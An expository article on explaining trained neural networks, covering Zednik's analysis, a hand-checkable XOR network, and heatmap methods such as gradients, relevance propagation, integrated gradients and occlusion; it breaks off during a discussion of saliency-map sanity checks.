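# Heatmaps, feature detectors and diagnostic classifiers as explanations of neural networks

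## Trained networks, explanation after training, and four questions about a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. Such networks classify images, recognise speech and write text, but the people who build them often cannot say how a network produced a particular output. The research field of explainable artificial intelligence tries to explain this. Three of its methods are applied to networks that have already been trained. Input heatmapping is used to find the parts of an input that bear on the output, feature-detector visualisation to find the feature that an internal unit responds to, and diagnostic classification to find the information that the network's internal state carries. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), the philosopher Carlos Zednik compared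 the three methods and asked which questions about a network each can answer. He took his standard from David Marr, a vision scientist whose 1982 book *Vision* shaped how cognitive scientists think about explanation.

### Units, layers, weights and gradients

The basic element of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight that belongs to that connection, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for the input in question. A popular choice of fixed function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU for short, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

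ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

So ReLU(2) is 2 and ReLU(−0.5) is 0. Without the kink at zero, stacking units would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each later layer works on the activations of the layer before it, and the output layer gives the result, perhaps one score for "cat" and another for "dog". The layers in between are called hidden layers. Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input.

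Training sets the weights. The training procedure runs the network on examples, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The rate of change for each weight is a derivative, and the list of these derivatives for all the weights is the gradient. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently by starting at the output and moving backwards one layer at a time. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process over many examples.

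Gradients are useful beyond training because they can also measure how an output would change with a pixel or with the activation of a hidden unit. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(2x − 1) has an activation of 5 at x = 3. Its gradient with respect to x is 2 there, so a small increase in x raises the activation by twice as much. At x = 0, the activation and the gradient are both 0, because 2x − 1 is negative and stays negative when x changes slightly. A gradient therefore describes how a unit responds near one input, and the same unit can have a different gradient at another input.

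### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 or 1. It has one hidden layer of three units and one output, y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5)

h3 = ReLU(x1)

y = h1 − 4·h2 + 0·h3

There are only four possible inputs, so one short table holds everything the network can do.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
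| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the two inputs add up to 2, so h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.5, and the output is 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. The network computes whether exactly one input is on, a function called exclusive or (XOR). The activation of h1 is the number of inputs that are on. The activation of h2 is zero unless both are on, in which case its weight of −4 cancels the contribution of h1. h3 copies x1 but does not affect the output, because its outgoing weight is zero.

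The textbook chapter *The XOR Problem* describes XOR as the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer perceptron (a network with no hidden layer) cannot compute. To prove that it cannot, suppose that a weighted sum w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero if and only if exactly one input is on. The input (0,0) then requires b ≤ 0. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) require w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, and adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Hence w1 + w2 + b > −b ≥ 0. But the input (1,1) requires w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, which is a contradiction.

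A hidden layer removes the obstacle by rearranging the inputs. Cinar and Gaussier's lecture slides, *Multilayer Perceptrons*, reproduce the standard illustration from the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in which the hidden layer maps (1,0) and (0,1) to the same point. A linear rule that rises with h1 and falls with h2 is then enough. The same happens here, since both inputs give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 and differ only in h3, which has no effect on y.

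### Why a full list of weights does not explain a large network

Twelve numbers specify the small network (nine weights and three biases), and a patient reader can work out the mechanism from them in a minute or two, but this does not scale to large networks. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while describing the same network after training takes millions of weights. Researchers have all those weights, know every elementary operation and can inspect any activation. Yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

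Lillicrap and Kording base their diagnosis on compressibility, meaning whether a short description can do the same job as a long one. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for the board game Go, where a handful of rules always leaves out most of what a strong player needs. Lillicrap and Kording expect object-recognition networks to resemble Go, because much of what such a network needs is detail about a complicated world. They cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. At the time, these attempts could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the shrunken networks were no easier for a human to read.

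The argument, if it is sound, rules out a description that is short enough for a person to hold in mind and also performs as well as the network. Many people want much less from an explanation, such as a radiologist who asks which region of a scan drove one diagnosis. Lillicrap and Kording leave room for partial descriptions, at least in neuroscience, where they allow that a lossy model of eye movement might help with prediction. But they wrote in 2019 that no one familiar with sensitivity analysis, visualisation or the removal of units would claim that these tools gave a good understanding of the leading models of the day.

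*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) lists newer methods, including sparse dictionary learning, which breaks activations down into simpler components, and attribution graphs, which trace chains of computation through larger models. It also cites reviews of the problems that remain open. In the paper's own experiment, a language model receives only another network's weights, written out as text, and cannot run that network. The paper compares this to reading a program rather than observing a computation. Heatmapping, feature-detector visualisation and diagnostic classification are all closer to observing a computation, because they need the network to run on actual inputs.

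Zednik gives a more direct reason why the weights explain so little. They interact nonlinearly, so it is often impossible to predict whether changing one will transform the network's behaviour or barely affect it. He adds that deep networks can form internal representations of abstract properties that do not correspond to individual weights, and that an explanation should probably refer to these representations rather than to the weights.

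### Opacity

A person can have all of a network's weights and still not understand it. To explain what that person lacks, Zednik uses a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), which is about scientific simulations rather than neural networks. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a time t if and only if the agent "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is "essentially epistemically opaque" to the agent if the agent's own nature makes that knowledge impossible. Humphreys thinks simulations meet this stronger condition because no human can examine and justify every step of such a long, fast computation.

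On this definition, opacity is relative to a person. The small network above is transparent to a reader who has worked through the table, and opaque to someone who has seen only its inputs and outputs. Even having the complete record doesn't guarantee transparency. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water, which would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature.

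The definition's main weakness is that Humphreys leaves the phrase "epistemically relevant" largely open. He remarks in a footnote that relevance depends on the kind of process, and he observes that a step in a proof may matter to one mathematician and be trivial to another. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), take the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification, so a process is opaque to anyone who cannot access and survey those steps. For Zednik, by contrast, an element is something like a step between input and output, and it is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another step or the final result. His reading suits the three methods better, since people who use a heatmap usually want to know what produced an output and only sometimes whether the output is justified. It also means that different people may need different elements, and Zednik builds much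 of his paper on this point.

In 2021 Humphreys described the condition of deep networks as "representational opacity", according to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026). In earlier work with Alvarado, he had raised the possibility that some machine representations match no familiar linguistic concept and may remain permanently unknowable. That would be a serious obstacle for any method whose results a person has to recognise and name.

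### Explanation after training, and three ways of attempting it

Researchers obtain a post-hoc explanation by analysing a network after training, without changing how it is built. Zednik contrasts this with modifying machine-learning methods to avoid opacity from the start. Other writers use the term more narrowly. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, contrasted post-hoc explanation with transparency. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) says that transparency concerns how a model functions internally, while post-hoc interpretation concerns how it behaved and why. Diagnostic classifiers are hard to place in this scheme because they examine the inside of a network that is already complete. The broader definition covers them, and *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) follows it, counting both heatmaps (which it calls "importance measures") and diagnostic classifiers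 ("probing") as post-hoc methods.

Input heatmapping scores each element of a single input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by its relevance to one output, and displays the scores as a picture or a list. Zednik discusses it in the part of his paper on what a system does and why, using handwritten digit recognition as his example.

Researchers searching for feature detectors look for a unit or small group of units that meets three conditions: it responds reliably to a recognisable feature, few other units respond to that feature as reliably, and it affects the output. Zednik discusses this search under the question of how a system works, using the example of networks that generate pictures of churches, in which some units are associated with trees.

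In diagnostic classification, researchers train a second, usually small, model to predict a chosen piece of information from the first network's activations. Zednik presents this as an alternative when no single unit carries the information. His example is a network that evaluates arithmetic expressions with nested brackets.

The name of the feature-detector method varies. Zednik's preprint uses "feature-detector identification", while the abstract of the journal version, *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), uses "feature-detector visualization". Visualisation is one way to identify a detector. A researcher makes or collects images that strongly activate a unit and looks for what they have in common. A researcher can also find a candidate detector without such images, by checking which units respond when a labelled feature is present.

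### What, why, how and where

Zednik draws four questions from Marr's account and illustrates them with a program that assesses loan applications.

- A what-question asks for the mapping from inputs to outputs. For the loan program, the answer states which risk score results from each combination of income, date of birth and address.
- A why-question asks which regularity in the world that mapping tracks. Here the answer concerns actual applicants, for example the relation between people's earnings and their ability to repay.
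- A how-question asks for the intermediate states, and the transitions between them, that lead from input to output. An answer might mention a category that the program forms along the way, such as "foolhardy applicant".
- A where-question asks which physical components carry out those steps.

Marr assigned what and why to the computational level of analysis, how to the algorithmic level, and where to the implementational level.

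Two of these words have a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A "why" question here is not about a motive or the history of the training run. Zednik warns against confusing the program that a network executes with the learning algorithm that produced it. Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying architectures, loss functions and learning rules, but this advice mostly concerns a fifth question, how the network came to be as it is. "Where" refers to hardware. The label h2 identifies a step in a calculation rather than a physical location, and on an ordinary processor the same circuits may well compute h1 a moment earlier.

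For the small network, the x and y columns of the table completely answer the what-question, and the explanation that h2 cancels h1 answers the how-question. The why-question has no answer until the inputs stand for something. Suppose x1 and x2 are the positions of two switches on a staircase, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one is up. The network's output then tracks whether the lamp is on, although the weights have not changed.

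## How an input heatmap is computed

Zednik says that a heatmap emphasises the pixels most responsible for a classification, but "responsible" can mean at least three things. A heatmap may show how quickly the output changes when a pixel gets slightly brighter, how much of the output a pixel accounts for, or how far the output drops when the pixel is removed. These three quantities agree for some inputs, but for others they differ in size and sometimes in sign, even in the small XOR network.

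In the formulas below, F(x) is the output under study for an input x, xᵢ is one element of that input, and Rᵢ is its relevance score. In an image classifier, F is usually the score of one class, so the same photograph has one heatmap for "cat" and another for "dog".

### The gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly the pixel influences the score. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The relevance score is the size of the derivative:

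Rᵢ = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

To compute the map, one runs the network on the image and then uses backpropagation to find the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel values. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value. The map requires a single backward pass. They note that Baehrens and colleagues used a similar technique for other classifiers in 2010.

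Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their network had learned only from image labels, and its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on marked object positions. Because a gradient map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they extended the bright area to neighbouring regions of similar colour before drawing a box around it.

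In the small network, the gradient at (1,0) is (1,1), so both inputs get the same score even though x2 is off. Increasing x2 slightly would raise y, but increasing it all the way to 1 would lower y from 1 to 0, because h2 becomes active once x2 passes 0.5. The gradient at (1,0) does not reflect this later drop.

### Gradient times input

In a linear model, the product of a weight and a pixel's value is the amount that the pixel adds to the score. The same product for a deep network is

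Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

At (1,0) this gives (1,0), since x2 is 0. A positive score now marks evidence for the class and a negative score evidence against it.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, credit this method to Shrikumar and colleagues and point out a side effect of the multiplication. The factor xᵢ, which does not depend on the network's weights, carries the visible outlines of a photograph into the map. A map can therefore look sensible partly because it resembles the photograph. This became a concern when researchers randomised networks' weights and saw some maps barely change. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

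Both the gradient map and gradient times input fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both methods give x no relevance, although x is the only input that could have raised the output. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require a property they call sensitivity: if an input differs from a reference input in only one element, and the outputs differ, that element must get a nonzero score.

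### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity to divide among the inputs. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to F(x). It passes this relevance to the units that feed it, they pass it on in turn, and the process stops at the pixels. The total should stay the same in every layer, a property known as conservation:

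F(x) = sum of relevance in the last hidden layer = … = sum of relevance over the inputs

Conservation alone does not settle how to divide the relevance. At (1,0) the small network's output is 1, and the scores (1,0), (0,1) and (5,−4) all add up to 1. Bach and colleagues accordingly define the method by constraints that several algorithms can meet. Their basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each lower unit sent it. Let zᵢⱼ be the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to unit j, and let zⱼ be the sum of these products plus the bias bⱼ. Unit i then receives from unit j

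R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

and its own relevance is the sum of everything it receives. At (1,0) the whole output came from h1, which gets a relevance of 1. h1 is the sum of x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0.

The bias takes a share too. What the lower units receive from unit j adds up to Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), so this rule conserves relevance only approximately when a network has biases. A second difficulty is that zⱼ may be close to zero, in which case the fraction becomes enormous. Bach and colleagues add a small positive number ε, the stabiliser, which moves the denominator away from zero:

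R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ if zⱼ ≥ 0, and zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ − ε) · Rⱼ if zⱼ < 0

The stabiliser absorbs some relevance, and a very large ε absorbs all of it. An alternative rule avoids this loss by normalising the positive and negative contributions separately and weighting them by factors α and β, which add up to 1.

For the input (1,1), the output unit receives 2 from h1 and −2 from h2, so zⱼ = 0 and the basic rule divides by zero. The stabilised rule gives a finite fraction, but the relevance to be divided is the output, which is 0, so both inputs receive zero relevance.

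The treatment of the bias can change the scores greatly, as a nearby input shows. Suppose x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.9. Then h1 = 1.9, h2 = 0.4 and the output is 0.3. The basic rule gives x1 a score of −3 and x2 a score of −2.7, while the bias of h2 receives +6. If the denominator leaves out the bias, as in the simpler formula Bach and colleagues use to introduce the idea, the scores are about 0.16 and 0.14. These scores are positive instead of negative, and they add up to the output on their own.

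Gradient times input also gives the scores of −3 and −2.7. An active ReLU unit has an activation equal to zⱼ, so the ratio Rⱼ/zⱼ passes backwards through the network exactly as a derivative does. In a network of ReLU units, the basic rule and gradient times input therefore agree whenever no denominator is zero. Their scores differ only because of the stabiliser, the treatment of biases, or rules such as the one with α and β.

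Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Their example is this pair:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two formulas give the same output for every input, and at (3,1) that output is 1. With the bias left out of the denominator, the scores are (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Each pair adds up to 1, so relevance is conserved, but the scores depend on how the network is built. With the bias included, both networks get (3, −1), but these scores add up to 2 instead of 1, so relevance is not conserved.

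Sundararajan and colleagues hold that equivalent networks, which give the same output for every input, should always get the same scores. They call this implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that the scores might otherwise reflect the architecture. That is a fault in a heatmap meant to describe how outputs depend on inputs, but less clearly a fault for someone who wants to know how one particular network reached its output, since equivalent networks can take different steps.

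To draw a heatmap, Bach and colleagues divide every score by the largest absolute score in the image, so that all values lie between −1 and 1, and then assign colours to the values. This makes the strongest pixel equally vivid in every image, however weak the evidence was, so they suggest dividing by a maximum over many images to compare them. Different layers of a network can also use different rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a 2020 paper on tissue images, used a stabiliser of 1 in the final classification layer and the rule with α and β in the convolutional layers below. It showed evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue.

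### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that registers an input even where the output has levelled off and that gives equivalent networks equal scores. Their solution, integrated gradients, begins with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of a signal. For photographs they use a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

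Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the levelling-off example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1.

The scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs:

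Σᵢ Rᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the small changes along a path gives the total change. If the output at the baseline is 0, the scores add up to the output itself, so completeness corresponds to conservation in relevance propagation. Completeness also makes the size of a score meaningful. For example, in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of one prediction and all other pairs for −3%.

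At (1,1) in the small network, with (0,0) as the baseline, the two inputs rise together from 0 to 1. Only h1 is active until they reach 0.75, and the gradient with respect to each input is 1. After that, h2 is active too and the gradient is −3. The average gradient is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0, so each input gets a score of 0. At (1,0), the gradient is 1 along the whole line from the baseline, so the scores are (1,0).

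A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found in 2017 that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness can also be used to check the approximation. With ten points on the line to (1,1), each input gets −0.2, for a total of −0.4. The true difference in output is 0, so ten points are too few.

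Any other path that leads steadily from the baseline to the input would also give complete scores. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by proving that no other single path always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In XOR, for example, x1 and x2 can swap places without changing the output, so they should get equal scores whenever their values and baselines are equal. The proof doesn't rule out methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley values.

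### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The relevance score is the drop in the output:

Rᵢ = F(x) − F(x with element i replaced)

In one picture of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face with the square sharply lowered the probability of that breed, and the network's most probable answer became "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball. In a picture of a car, the most active group of units in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the final classification depended most on a wheel, so strong internal activity does not reliably show which region matters for the output.

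The method requires one run of the network for every position of the square, and the result depends on the square's size and colour. The altered photograph may also be unlike anything in the training data, which can lower the output even if the hidden region was unimportant.

If the replacement value is 0, the small network's scores at (1,0) are again (1,0). At (1,1) the output is 0, and replacing either input with 0 raises it to 1, so each input gets a score of 0 − 1 = −1.

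### Grad-CAM, LIME and Shapley values

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, produces a heatmap for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer contains many grids of units, and all units in one grid respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each unit in a late convolutional layer and averages these gradients over each grid to get one weight per grid. It then multiplies each grid's activations by its weight, adds up the grids, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The map shows roughly where the evidence for a class lies, at the resolution of the grid.

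LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, comes from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. It runs the network on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the outputs. The simple model's weights are the relevance scores. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered copies may all lie where the output is flat, and that the method takes a lot of computation for images. In the small network, too, the scores depend on the choice of copies. Very slight changes around (1,1) give each input a weight of −3, while an evenly weighted fit to all four rows of the XOR table gives each a weight of 0.

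Shapley values come from the theory of how to share costs and gains among several parties. The method switches the elements from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each element's changes over every possible order. At (1,1) an input adds 1 if it goes first and subtracts 1 if it goes second, so each gets 0. The results can differ from those of integrated gradients. For min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3), integrated gradients give x1 the entire score of 1, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. They favour integrated gradients partly because Shapley values require more computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 elements, and going through every order of them is infeasible.

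### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

The scores for the small network are as follows, with 0 as the baseline or replacement wherever a method needs one.

| Method | Scores at (1,0) | Scores at (1,1) | What a score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | −3, −3 | Rate at which the output changes with the input |
| Gradient times input | 1, 0 | −3, −3 | That rate times the input's value |
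| Relevance propagation, stabilised | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | Share of the output, passed back layer by layer |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | Share of the difference from the baseline |
| Shapley values | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | Average change when the input switches on |
| Occlusion | 1, 0 | −1, −1 | Change when the input alone switches off |

At (1,0) only the plain gradient stands apart. At (1,1) there are three different answers, and each is correct for the quantity it measures.

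The gradient measures sensitivity. If x1 falls from 1 to 0.9, the output rises by 0.3, matching the gradient of −3. Gradient times input extends that rate down to x1 = 0, as if the network were linear, so removing x1 would raise the output to 3. The true output is 1, because h2 reaches zero when x1 drops to 0.5, and the output falls as x1 decreases further.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values measure how much each input contributes to the difference between two outputs. The outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) are both 0, so complete scores must add up to 0, and since the two inputs are interchangeable, each must get 0. The inputs still matter, because they first raise the output to 1.5 and then bring it back down, and the two effects cancel. Relevance propagation also gives 0, but because it divides up the output itself, which is 0 here. At (1, 0.9), its basic rule gives −3 and −2.7, while integrated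 gradients give about 0.16 and 0.14.

Occlusion measures how a network's output changes when part of the input is removed. Removing one element at a time cannot show the effect of removing several together. For example, suppose two switches control a staircase lamp. Both switches are up, the lamp is off, and moving either switch turns it on. If off counts as 0 and on as 1, each switch gets a score of −1, the original output minus the output after the switch is moved. This score describes the effect of moving one switch well. But the two scores add up to −2, while moving both switches leaves the lamp off, a change of 0.

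The choice of baseline can change the explanation as much as the choice of method. Take the input (1,0), with the first switch up, the second down and the lamp on. With a baseline of (0,0), integrated gradients give (1,0), attributing the lamp being on to the first switch being up. With a baseline of (1,1), they give (0,1), attributing it to the second switch being down. Occlusion gives the same two sets of scores with replacement values of 0 and 1, and both sets are complete.

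Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, but here both candidates have an output of exactly 0. They also ask that the baseline contain no signal, partly because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero, and a map computed from that picture would partly describe the microscope. But neither position of a light switch counts as the absence of a signal. Photographs have a milder version of this problem. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel never gets any relevance, even if it is part of a pupil that the network uses to recognise a face. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of random noise would also contain no object, but they prefer black, partly because the resulting maps show edges more cleanly.

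### Heatmaps for transformer language models

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token by a long list of numbers called an embedding. In every layer, an operation called attention compares each token with the others to compute attention weights, then uses those weights to form a weighted average of what the other tokens contain. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A heatmap for such a model usually explains the score of one possible next token by giving each token in the preceding text a relevance score.

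In 2019 Jain and Wallace found that attention weights, which can themselves be read as a heatmap, do not always agree with gradient-based measures of importance. A token can also affect the output by routes other than attention. Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised this objection in 2017 about networks that combined attention with other forms of memory.

All the methods above can run on a transformer, but they score each of a token's hundreds or thousands of embedding values separately, and people want one score per token. Kokhlikyan and colleagues add up these scores, so a total near zero may mean either that the token had little relevance or that its positive and negative scores cancelled.

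Much of the recent work adapts relevance propagation to transformers. Researchers had already used the method on text before transformers became dominant. The 2017 paper *What is relevant in a text document?*, for instance, scored how much each word in a document counted for or against each possible topic. Attention complicates the procedure because the basic rule assumes fixed weights, but the network computes new attention weights for every text. The output of an attention step is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, so the procedure has to pass relevance back to both. AttnLRP, a widely used set of rules that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, which keeps the total unchanged.

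Other parts of a transformer need their own rules. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), relevance passes unchanged through an activation function that acts on each unit separately. The paper also notes that early versions from 2022 did not pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks.

A program can compute the scores in one backward pass by replacing the derivatives of some operations with modified ones. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does this for a transformer that forecasts time series. Its relevance score is the input times the modified gradient, so the newest form of relevance propagation still closely resembles gradient times input. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a program that doesn't need separate code for each model. The program follows the record of operations that standard software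 keeps for computing gradients, and passes relevance on from an operation once all the relevance due to it has arrived. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies the AttnLRP rules to models that process text together with other data such as images, and uses the token scores while the model is running to reduce false statements.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, found that earlier rules drop the relevance that belongs to a token's position, which breaks conservation. Transformers have no built-in representation of word order, so they need additional numbers to encode each token's position. Some models add a position vector to the embedding at the start. If an embedding value of 3 and a position value of 1 add up to 4, and this sum has a relevance of 2, then 1.5 belongs to the token and 0.5, which earlier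 methods dropped, belongs to its position. Other models, including the LLaMA family of language models, encode position in every attention step by rotating the vectors that the network compares. Bakish and colleagues give rules for both designs and combine token and position relevance into one score per token. They keep only positive values when combining them, so the displayed scores need not add up to the model's output.

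They compared their method with AttnLRP on the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3. One test removes tokens from least to most relevant and measures how far the output shifts. A good ranking keeps the shift small. Their method's shift was about 8% smaller than AttnLRP's on multiple-choice questions (63.4 against 68.9) and about 3% smaller on next-token prediction with Wikipedia text.

The improvement is modest and not universal. On a small LLaMA model trained to classify film reviews, the new method did slightly worse than AttnLRP on the same measure. On image transformers, it did worse in three of six comparisons when the most relevant parts of the picture were removed first. Bakish and colleagues also tried scores based on position relevance alone. These had an error of 63.1 on the multiple-choice questions, marginally better than the combined method, so a ranking can do well on this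 test while leaving out everything that reached the output through the tokens' own embeddings.

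## What a heatmap shows about the network and what it leaves out

People usually judge a heatmap by eye. If a network labels a photograph "dog" and the map highlights the dog, the map seems right. A map that agrees with what a person would have pointed to is plausible, but it may not be faithful. A faithful map "accurately reflects the actual decision-making process of the model" (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Saliency Maps*). If the network is badly trained, a faithful map of it can look like nonsense. A map can also be plausible but unfaithful, for example if it outlines a dog that the network ignored.

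Nobody has an independent record of why a network produced its output to compare with the heatmap, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They delete the highlighted pixels and see whether the output drops, scramble the network's weights and see whether the heatmap changes, or plant a shortcut in the training data and see whether the heatmap reveals it.

### A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

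An old story among computer scientists illustrates what heatmaps might be good for. An army trains a network to tell photographs with tanks from those without. The network does very well on photographs held back from training, then fails in the field. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably apocryphal, since versions disagree on the details and nobody has traced it to a published experiment.

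As a thought experiment, the tank story still makes a fair point. The held-back photographs could not expose the fault because the weather was linked to the tanks in those pictures too. A heatmap might have exposed it by marking the sky instead of the tank. But if the network used the average brightness of the whole picture, every pixel would contribute a little. The heatmap would then show a faint haze all over, and the viewer would have to guess that it meant "weather".

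In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a classifier trained on photographs from PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition competition whose organisers had collected them automatically from Flickr. On some pictures of horses, the relevance was concentrated on a line of copyright text near the edge. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, report that about 20% of the horse training images had such text. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reacting to unintended cues from its questioners.

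The classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, not a deep neural network. This older design describes an image by statistics about its small patches and passes these statistics to a separately trained decision rule. Relevance propagation works on it because the method only needs a way to divide each output among the quantities that produced it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture, and the classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap because they show that the tag changed the output. The heatmap helped them choose what to edit. This was valuable because, according to Samek and Müller (2019) in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers and participants had overlooked the tags for many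 years.

Similar shortcuts have turned up in many other systems. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists medical imaging models that pick up hospital identifiers and scanner properties, and language models that pick up patterns in their prompts. But the copyright tag was unusually easy to find with a heatmap because it was small, sharply bounded, and obviously out of place once somebody looked at it.

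### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a minimum requirement for these maps. If a map depends on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

They examined the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, along with three variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an input. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. They used Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, and several small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

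In the model parameter randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers. In one version they started at the output and worked down, so that more and more of the network became random. In another they randomised a single layer and left the rest alone. They compared the maps from before and after in four ways:

- Spearman rank correlation of the scores with their signs, which checks whether the pixels keep the same order.
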